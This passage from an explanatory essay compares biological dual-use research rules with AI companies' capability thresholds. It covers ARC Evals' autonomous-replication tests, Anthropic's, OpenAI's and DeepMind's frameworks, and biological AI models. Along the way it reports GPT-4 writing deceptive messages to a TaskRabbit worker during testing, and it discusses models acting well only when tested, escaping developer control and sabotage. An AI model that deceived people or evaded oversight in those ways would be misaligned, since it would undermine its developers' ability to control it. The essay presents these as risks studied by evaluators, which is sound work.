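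The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, made the same comparison. Its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* suggests that AI researchers could sort their work into categories like the CDC's biosafety levels, with a different publication strategy for each. In a May 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, the organization again looked to biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields experienced in handling dangerous information.

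### The first tests for dangerous abilities

By 2023 the leading developers mostly kept their models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. Brundage and colleagues had discussed this arrangement as a way to limit misuse. It also gave developers a natural point to test a model, before anyone else could use it.

An early set of such tests came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. The team, now called METR, published an update on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude on March 17, 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was testing for an ability that *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model with this ability could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with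 new obstacles. The worry was that such a model could earn money, rent computers and keep itself running without permission.

In one exercise, the evaluators had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. They concluded that casual users were very unlikely to get the versions they tested close to autonomous replication, at least without further training. They also found that better prompts and tools made a noticeable difference, so they would have to repeat the tests as these improved.

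In May 2023, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes set out a general case for such tests. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe social and political disruption. They wanted developers to find out whether a model was capable of causing such harm and whether it was inclined to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

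- finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems;
- deceiving people;
- persuading and manipulating people;
- planning and gaining political influence;
- acquiring existing weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological weapons;
- making and adapting long-term plans;
- building or improving other AI systems;
- knowing that it is an AI model, and whether someone is testing it;
- escaping from its developer's control and spreading.

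This list describes things a model could do, whereas the DURC categories describe ways an experiment could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Biological weapons appear only as an example under one item, and several of the other items matter mainly because a model might act against its developer's wishes. Shevlane and colleagues recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if it would be able to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful aims of its own. Reviewers applying the DURC definition instead consider whether someone could directly misuse the results.

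Developers were meant to use test results to make decisions at several stages. They would test smaller models before a large training run and keep testing during it. If the results were worrying enough, developers would delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a weaker model. Before release, they would assess the risks again, perhaps with outside auditors, and decide on safeguards. They would continue testing after release and tighten security around any model that might be dangerous.

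The paper contains most of the parts of a trigger, but not a definite threshold. Shevlane and colleagues did not specify how good at hacking a model had to be before a developer should stop. They also warned that tests could miss abilities. Many months after GPT-3 came out, researchers had found that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. A model might also behave well only during a test if it recognized that it was being tested.

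They compared their proposal to the safety standards for food, drugs, airliners and cars, which also rely on product testing. Virology appears in the paper once, in a discussion of risks from the tests themselves. They wrote that deliberately training a model to have a dangerous ability in order to study it would arguably be comparable to gain-of-function research, and might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. Neither DURC nor the NSABB appears in the text or the references.

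Five of these authors, including Clark and Shahar Avin, had also worked on the 2018 report on malicious use. Jess Whittlestone had cowritten the 2019 papers on publication, and Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had compared AI with computer security in 2020. So several of the people thinking about dangerous capabilities in 2023 knew that biology had dealt with similar problems.

### A proposal to apply DURC to language models

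Also in May 2023, *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* proposed adapting the DURC framework to AI, a connection that Shevlane and colleagues had not made. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), researchers at CEA-Saclay, a French government research center, wrote the paper and revised it that December. They mistakenly attributed the usual definition of DURC to the Fink report rather than the NSABB, but they took their categories directly from the NSABB's 2007 list and found an equivalent in AI for each.

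| NSABB category | Proposed equivalent for language models |
| --- | --- |
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Producing persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, or making cyberattacks more effective. |
| Disrupts immunity or immunization | Outpacing defenses such as fact-checking, watermarks and content moderation. |
| Confers resistance to treatment, or helps evade detection | Behaving in ways that people cannot predict, detect or reliably control. |
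| Increases stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate | Disguising malicious code or text, and generating harmful language faster than people can manage. |
| Alters host range or tropism | Becoming so cheap to build and run that many more people can misuse them. |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Making people and professions dependent on AI, and eroding trust in information. |
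| Generates a novel agent or reconstitutes an extinct one | Developing new abilities that cause new kinds of harm, or applying known attacks in new ways. |

Some of these equivalents work fairly well. A model that gets past content filters evades a defense in roughly the way a vaccine-resistant virus does. Others are strained. For example, the proposed equivalent of host range, which determines who a pathogen can infect, is about who can become an attacker.

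A bigger problem is that almost any capable language model would match most of the list. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that research on large language models and generative AI in general could be considered DURC. In biology, officials use the categories to pick out a small number of projects for closer attention, but a version that covered nearly every large language model would not help anyone decide which ones needed stronger safeguards.

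Grinbaum and Adomaitis did not want to prohibit the research, and they acknowledged the framework's weaknesses. They thought the NSABB's guidance had failed to make a lasting impact on science, partly because working scientists found its language hard to apply. They also doubted that anyone could settle the balance of risks and benefits for AI when experts still disagreed about it for gain-of-function research. Enforcement was another obstacle, because the US government enforces DURC policy mainly through research funding, but private companies pay for most of the leading AI models.

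They still saw political value in the label, because it would signal that governments understood how much language models could affect society. Their practical recommendations included standard tests for deliberate abuse and independent red teaming for unintended harm. They also wanted watermarks on AI-generated text, better training data, clear rules for sharing responsibility, and restraint in filtering what models write. They did not say what test results would require a developer to hold back a model.

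### What Hadshar's survey said about DURC

In the summer of 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was gathering case studies of standards in other industries. He later wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer on if-then commitments. *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023) was written in response to his call for proposals. Hadshar spent about 40 hours on the survey in July, working for the consulting firm Arb Research and drawing on background reading and interviews with experts.

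The survey's table of US standards lists the 2012 and 2014 DURC policies in one row. Hadshar calls them voluntary standards for federally funded research and adds that federal agencies have to assess the risks and have a risk mitigation plan whenever they fund DURC. The row does not mention the seven categories or the agent list. The P3CO framework has its own row, which describes it as a voluntary standard for gain-of-function research.

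"Voluntary" is a little misleading here, because a university that ignored the DURC policies could lose its federal funding, and HHS agencies were not free to ignore the P3CO framework.

A reader who knew about DURC only from this table would have learned that the government required risk assessments and safeguards for some dangerous research, but not how a project qualified, which is the part of DURC policy most like a capability threshold.

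The survey was more useful on how standards succeed or fail. Hadshar found that biological standards were often reactions to particular events, such as the 2001 anthrax attacks. Many relied on lists of agents, though she noted a partial shift toward assessing the risk of the work itself. She also found that weak reporting made it very hard to tell whether standards worked, and that the same body sometimes funded research and judged its safety.

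Her findings on voluntary rules were more encouraging for people who hoped AI companies would adopt some. Companies without NIH money didn't have to follow the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, but they may have followed them better than the universities that did. An organizer of the Asilomar conference thought companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid a public scandal. The guidelines also seem to have prevented legislation, though whether that was a success depends on whether legislation would have been better.

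### Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19. The policy dealt with catastrophes, which the company defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. The two main risks Anthropic saw were that people might misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and that a model might act and spread on its own.

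The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards:

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Examples are a chess program and a language model from 2018. | None. |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. Anthropic placed Claude 2 here. | Security against opportunistic thieves, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests, and tests for signs of ASL-3. |
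| ASL-3 | Substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. | Security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists and make theft expensive even for a state, strong protection against misuse, and intensive testing by experts. |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined. | Not yet defined. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. |

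The ASL-3 threshold for autonomy was more precise than the one for misuse. To meet the autonomy threshold, a model had to succeed at least half the time on a set of tasks developed with advice from ARC Evals. To meet the misuse threshold, it had to increase the risk "substantially" compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic conceded that this was difficult to test and that experts disagreed about how an attack might happen. DURC reviewers face a similar difficulty when deciding whether a threat is "significant".

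Anthropic added rules to make it harder to excuse a dangerous model. A model counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with extra work costing less than 1 percent of its training cost. Anthropic also could not argue that its model added little risk because a competitor's was already as dangerous. It could, however, move a model to a lower level if society's defenses improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere.

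Each level had two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures, mostly security, had to be in place before Anthropic trained or stored a model, because someone could steal and misuse it even if Anthropic never released it. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

Suppose that in 2024 Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2 and testing it during training. Biosecurity experts find that it gives much better help with a dangerous pathogen than a person could get from textbooks and the internet. The model has crossed the misuse threshold, so it needs ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic has to pause training if its security is not good enough. If security is adequate but users can still easily trick the model into giving dangerous advice, Anthropic may keep the model but has to delay deploying it. Training or deployment can go ahead once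 the missing safeguards are ready. The tests are meant to detect warning signs early enough for Anthropic to prepare before it has to stop.

This duty to pause was the strongest part of the policy. Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever it could build models that it could not yet protect. Under the DURC policies, a university team also had to wait until an agency approved its plan. But the team and the agency worked out safeguards for each project, while Anthropic set minimum safeguards for a whole class of models before it had built one. Anthropic also needed no outside agency's approval and could change the safety levels itself, although it promised to follow a formal process.

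Anthropic wrote that its safety levels were "modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards" and linked to Wikipedia's article on them. The resemblance is clearest in the containment measures, since both systems require more secure facilities for greater dangers. The deployment measures have no real equivalent in biosafety levels. They are closer to the part of a DURC plan that covers how researchers share their results, but the policy's opening account of its sources does not mention DURC.

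Anthropic also explained how the two systems differed. Laboratories already work with the pathogens at the highest biosafety levels, so safety experts know what they have to contain, but nobody had yet built the systems that the higher ASLs were meant for. Anthropic compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". When it announced the policy, it contrasted the need for frequent revisions with "the relatively stable BSL system".

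Anthropic gave ARC Evals most of the credit for the overall approach. It described its policy as "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, as well as government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. In the announcement, Anthropic went further and said ARC Evals had originated the responsible scaling framework that inspired its policy. By Anthropic's account, ARC Evals also gave much of the advice on testing for autonomy, and the policy's levels were loosely modeled on those used in biosafety.

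### ARC Evals' version and the government's definition

ARC Evals (now METR) published its own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. It describes the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of a model's dangerous capabilities. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes a definition in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

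A good policy would therefore set limits, meaning specific observations that would show it was unsafe to continue, and describe the protections needed to stay within them. For accountability, ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to criticize the policy and check whether the company was keeping its promises, and it did not want the company to be able to change the policy hastily or in secret. This standard was stricter than a formal process that the company ran for itself.

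ARC Evals did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. According to *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, it hoped they would be a quick way to try out methods that standards bodies, auditors and regulators could later use. The British government was also encouraging companies to adopt such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic repeated its promise to pause and said it wanted every leading developer to adopt something similar.

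The US government wrote dangerous capabilities into a legal definition that fall. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that performed very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

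- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many possible targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities. This resembles DURC review, in which a project can qualify before anyone considers how to reduce its risks. But "dual-use" described the whole model, while in DURC review it describes a particular piece of research.

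Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Until officials worked out better technical criteria, the order applied this duty mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In practice, the first trigger was the amount of computing power, which a company can calculate before training. The government was worried about the three capabilities, but a company had to report even if it had not found any of them in its model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

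OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded models on cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The grade for the last category depended partly on how much expertise a user would still need. A model would score "medium" if it gave experts meaningful extra help in making a known threat, and "high" if it gave such help to someone with only basic training in the field.

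OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It judged the model by the second score, so good enough safeguards could make an otherwise dangerous model acceptable. Anthropic's policy worked differently but had a similar effect. It set a model's level according to the model's abilities, and the company then had to meet the requirements for that level.

OpenAI replaced the beta version in April 2025 and removed persuasion from the main categories it tracked. Anthropic has also replaced version 1.0 of its policy.

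## 2024 to 2026: AI capability triggers in use, and biological AI models under both systems

Google DeepMind published its first frontier safety framework in May 2024, a few months after Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. That month, sixteen AI companies promised to have one by a summit in France in early 2025. The companies used different names for these policies, but Holden Karnofsky called the underlying idea an if-then commitment in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023.

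### Karnofsky's weapons-advice example

Karnofsky's example is a chatbot that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer of them want to. A model that could answer a novice's questions and diagnose a failed step from a photograph would give many more people the means to try.

Karnofsky calls the dangerous ability a tripwire. He describes an attacker with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky leaves the definition of "catastrophic" open but mentions COVID-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

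These figures make the tripwire fairly definite, but they are hard to test. Suppose a weapon takes five steps, and the novice has the same independent chance of completing each one. If that chance is 60 percent, the whole project succeeds about 8 percent of the time; at 65 percent, it succeeds about 12 percent of the time, and the model has crossed the tripwire. A small error in measuring the model's usefulness could therefore change whether it is judged to have crossed, which is one reason to act before a model reaches the tripwire.

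Karnofsky's primer describes an experiment that could improve the tests. A human expert plays a future AI model and advises volunteers by text message while they attempt harmless laboratory tasks, and a control group works without the expert. Researchers can then see which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and turn the conversations into quick tests for real models. If the expert's advice made little difference, the danger would look less plausible.

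The safeguards against misuse must withstand "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give advice it should refuse. Safeguards against theft matter because anyone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can retrain it to stop refusing. This is also an argument against publishing the weights, but Karnofsky didn't settle whether to publish them, since open models also have large benefits.

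The main attraction of this arrangement is that people can agree to it while disagreeing about when, or whether, dangerous models will exist. Those who expect them soon get a promise of safeguards, and those who doubt they will ever exist give up little beyond the cost of testing. A company can also work out which protections it will need and start hiring people to build them.

Karnofsky acknowledged that if-then commitments have limits. He didn't expect voluntary promises alone to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and he suggested that a company could include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. He also thought they suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. And the worst danger might be one that nobody had thought to list, a problem biologists had already met with their agent lists.

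### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categories | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Sabotage by AI gets separate, more tentative treatment. |
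| Main biological threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. |
| Higher biological threshold | The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. | "Critical": the model enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people. | None. |
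| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group. | The company's own governance bodies. |
| What follows | At the main threshold, the protections Anthropic introduced in 2025 or better ones. | At "High", safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development too. | A documented argument that the risk is acceptable before release, and stronger security. |

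All three companies define the danger largely by who could now cause it. The DURC categories describe changes to a pathogen, so work on an unaltered anthrax strain would usually match none of them. But a model could cross the main threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI by explaining published anthrax methods clearly enough for a novice to follow. DURC reviewers consider whether information is new, but a model can be dangerous without containing anything new because it can answer repeated questions and give sound advice, as a good teacher would.

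Such a threshold needs a baseline because it measures help beyond what people already have. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic uses as its baseline a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents a company from arguing that each new model adds only slightly to the last one. The P3CO framework had no rule for choosing a baseline, so people could disagree about which parent strain to compare with the Boston University coronavirus.

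Anthropic has changed the consequences of reaching the biological threshold more than the threshold itself. Its 2023 promise to pause no longer applies in every case. It also now allows arguments based on competitors' models, which it ruled out in 2023. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on such an argument.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for the model's safety, and it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Outside these cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause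 but does not promise one.

The company's reason is that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Karnofsky had allowed for this serious argument with his escape clause, but it means that the promise becomes weaker as competition increases. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it wouldn't follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

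### The biological threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Based on its tests, the company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the new model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

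That was enough under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which required the company to show that each new model was well below the threshold. If it could not, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold and then check whether the model needed even stronger protections.

The new protections included automatic filters that check conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users who have a legitimate need. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and tightened its defenses against theft. It could then release the model, much as NIH expected most DURC projects to go ahead with a mitigation plan.

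OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. It had earlier announced that it expected upcoming models to reach "High", and explained that the abilities behind scientific progress could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats.

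These decisions reverse the burden of proof in the DURC policies. A biology project stayed outside those policies unless someone could reasonably anticipate a listed effect, so an uncertain reviewer could let it through. Under the AI decisions, a model whose tests are inconclusive gets the stronger safeguards. This suits AI partly because caution disrupts a developer's work less. A developer can add filters and still sell the product, whereas a university team might have to wait five months for an agency to approve its plan. However, the filters can block ordinary questions from biologists.

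The weakness is that the developer writes the rule, designs the test and judges the result. It can also change the rule shortly before it has to comply, which a university could not do with the DURC policy. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders. Its reasoning, which may well be right, is given in the change log in the 2026 policy. The biological danger, according to the log, came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, so a few employees able to steal the model added little to it.

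Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, an error that favors the company. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests may have done this because they lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The company judged the resulting risk to be very small and disclosed the problem voluntarily.

As models improve, more of these decisions depend on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. But it also said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging people's work, although the threshold had not required one. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack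 abilities. It had rated earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, "High".

### The research threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

The threshold for automated research addresses a different danger, that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that all the other dangerous abilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

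In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). This is a much stronger condition than doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the effort need not produce twice the progress.

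The comparison has two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

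On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing before its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the third version, Anthropic based its new determination on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

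One day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, though with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy has separate tests for what a model can do and how fast the whole company is progressing.

METR, an outside organization, had already examined how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the threshold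 had not been crossed by then.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter in practice and is probably smaller than the measurement error. Any numerical threshold can awkwardly separate results this close, but with a definite number people can at least see what they disagree about.

### How close this is to "reasonably anticipated"

For Anthropic's test to be met, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling. The 2012 DURC policy covered a project that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect. Observing a doubling is like a laboratory discovering that its virus has become deadlier, and expecting one is like a reviewer forecasting the result of a proposed experiment. In both cases, a rule that applied only after the result appeared might come too late. This is a particular concern for Anthropic because the research behind a faster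 trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in test scores.

However, "reasonably" sets a standard independent of what the forecaster believes, so a funding agency could tell a university that any competent virologist would have expected the effect. Anthropic's rule depends on what Anthropic itself expects. METR could question the company's reasoning but could not overrule it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, which outsiders would need to see to judge a decision based on expectation.

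The required likelihood may also differ. Officials explained in 2024 that "reasonably anticipated" meant a non-trivial likelihood, which could be well below 50 percent. In ordinary English, a company that expects something thinks it will probably happen. Anthropic's policy doesn't give a figure, but its trigger is presumably harder to meet.

It also lacks any equivalent of "aims to produce". If AI policies had one, a company would meet the trigger as soon as it set out to automate its own research. That would catch ambitious plans early, but it might cover every leading developer, in which case it would do little to identify when stronger safeguards became urgent.

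The two systems differ most in their consequences. A university that identified DURC had to hold off on the research until an agency approved its plan. Anthropic can continue its work after meeting its research threshold, though it plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical AI development in what it calls an "eyes on everything" system, and publish its findings subject to outside review. According to Zinner, the company said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Anthropic's threshold therefore resembles "reasonably anticipated" only in the timing of the trigger. The company acts on a forecast, but no one else has to accept the forecast or approve the response.

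The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with listed "precursor" traits. Like the July 2026 biology policy, it would make a list of dangerous features grounds for prohibition instead of review. The bill has not become law, and it has drawn objections similar to those against the biology policy. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would cover systems people already use.

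### Biological AI models and the in silico exemption

Some AI models are built for biology. They are trained on DNA or protein sequences rather than mainly on ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict the shape of a protein or design a new one. A virologist might use one to predict which mutations would help a virus escape existing antibodies. That information would be useful for updating a vaccine and also for making a more dangerous virus.

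Neither system of review fully covers biological AI models. The company frameworks apply to each company's own models, but university groups and small laboratories build many of the biological models and often publish the weights. Biology rules apply at those universities, but mainly to work with actual pathogens.

Like the earlier DURC policies, the May 2024 DURC/PEPP policy did not require review of research done wholly by computer, but it encouraged institutions to oversee some of it. Officials were concerned about work that could produce a computer model directly enabling someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or a new biological agent or toxin. This was close to a capability trigger for AI, because the concern was what a model would enable. But institutions did not have to apply it, and officials set no test for whether a model qualified.

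President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold was 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Officials evidently thought a small biological model could be as worrying as a very large general one.

The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy is more permissive about computational research than about almost anything else. It exempts purely computational work, even work that may "design novel forms of biological agents", but it applies once a proposal includes plans to make or alter the agent.

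Suppose a university team wants federal money to train a model on coronavirus sequences and find mutations that would help a bat virus infect human cells. The team can train the model and use it to rank the most promising mutations. If the team then proposes to build a virus with those mutations, the project is very likely dangerous gain-of-function research, which no federal agency can fund. The ban takes effect only when somebody plans to handle a virus, even though the computer work might save another laboratory months of trial and error.

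This is in some tension with the rest of the policy, because officials told scientists to consider "informational" and "technological" risks as well as physical ones, and the U.S. Government's definition of significant negative consequences can include an "information hazard". A list of mutations that make a virus more infectious is a fairly clear example. The drafters may have wanted to avoid slowing a field the administration was promoting. Nextgov notes that biotechnology is a priority of the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in scientific research.

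The policy relies on the monitoring group that OSTP is to convene from several agencies, rather than on a rule. It doesn't give the group a deadline, a list of worrying abilities or any power to act on what it finds, but it does require officials to review the whole policy at least every four years and consider risks from new technology when they do.

### Ideas passing in both directions

Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues proposed a more specific approach in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), whose title adapts the DURC label. They argued that biologists' long experience identifying dangerous research could help people decide which abilities of biological models to test. They wanted models tested before release, with priority for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic.

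The dual-use research approach is easier to apply to biological AI models than to language models, for which Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed it in 2023. They had to find a chatbot behavior comparable to altering host range, while the counterpart in a biological model is the ability to design such an alteration. The focus on large-scale harm also keeps the category small, whereas almost any capable language model would have matched the earlier list.

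The National Academies' 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, grew out of a study that Biden's order on AI had requested. The committee found that existing biological models could help design simple things such as toxins, but could not design an entirely new virus, partly because scientists lacked the data to train them. It recommended an if-then strategy for monitoring, an idea it took from AI policy. If researchers collected a certain kind of dataset, officials should watch for a related ability in new models, and if that ability appeared, they should watch for what people made with it.

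This version is milder than Karnofsky's. Its first "if" is the existence of a dataset rather than a model's ability, and its "then" is closer observation rather than a safeguard. Starting with data makes sense because it gives officials more warning. A large set of measurements showing how mutations affect a virus's spread may exist well before anyone trains a model on it. Someone still has to decide how officials should respond to the warning.

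Six months after the committee's report, a large advance showed why it had wanted continuous monitoring. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. The team used a well-known phage as a guide, and the viruses are harmless to people, so the work was still some way from designing a new human pathogen.

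Ideas now seem to pass from AI policy to biology as well as the other way. The National Academies' report is the best example, since an AI order led to the study and the committee used the term "if-then", as people writing about AI do. That is an everyday phrase, though, and the committee could have arrived at staged monitoring without reading any company's framework. The July 2026 policy shows less sign of AI influence. Officials described its move away from agent lists as a shift to a "risk-based approach", but they took the seven outcomes from older biology rules, and biologists had criticized agent lists long before anyone wrote an AI framework.

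### Whether to review biological models by capability

The main argument for such a review is that developers can test a model before release and fix or withhold it if the results are bad. Once they publish the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no later policy can recall them. The present rules would not cover someone abroad who downloads the model, or a private laboratory without federal funding.

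A capability trigger would also be more precise than the alternatives. The computing thresholds in Biden's order treated two equally large models alike, even if one was trained only on crop genes and the other on human viruses. A rule based on training data could distinguish them, although it might wrongly restrict a model that was trained on virus sequences but predicts nothing dangerous.

Testing is the greatest difficulty. Reviewers can compare a language model's advice with what an expert would say, but the only sure way to learn whether a predicted mutation makes a virus more transmissible is to make the virus. Doing so could be the most dangerous part of the review, and the government stopped funding that sort of experiment in July 2026. Developers could test predictions on harmless viruses or check them against published experiments, but success with a bacteriophage is weak evidence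 about a human pathogen, and the model may have learned the published results in training.

Preventing misuse without losing benefits is also harder for biological models than for chatbots. Anthropic can block most help with weapons while leaving nearly all other uses of Claude unaffected. But a model that predicts how a virus will escape immunity does the same calculation for a vaccine designer and an attacker, so a filter cannot easily distinguish between them. The practical choice may be to restrict who can use the model, which would hurt scientists in poorer countries who depend on free tools.

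Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data instead. The Arc Institute and its partners excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from the training data for their Evo models. This is a sensible precaution, but someone with the weights can train the model further on the missing data, much of which is public. Discussing language models, Karnofsky also objected that developers may not find all the relevant data and that removing it can make a model worse at legitimate science.

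A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay experts to test a model for months, but a doctoral student usually can't. Most biological models are probably harmless, so reviewing all of them would repeat the problem that led officials to keep the DURC agent list in 2014. A short screening question could limit testing to, for instance, teams that train on data from human or animal viruses or that intend to predict one of the seven outcomes.

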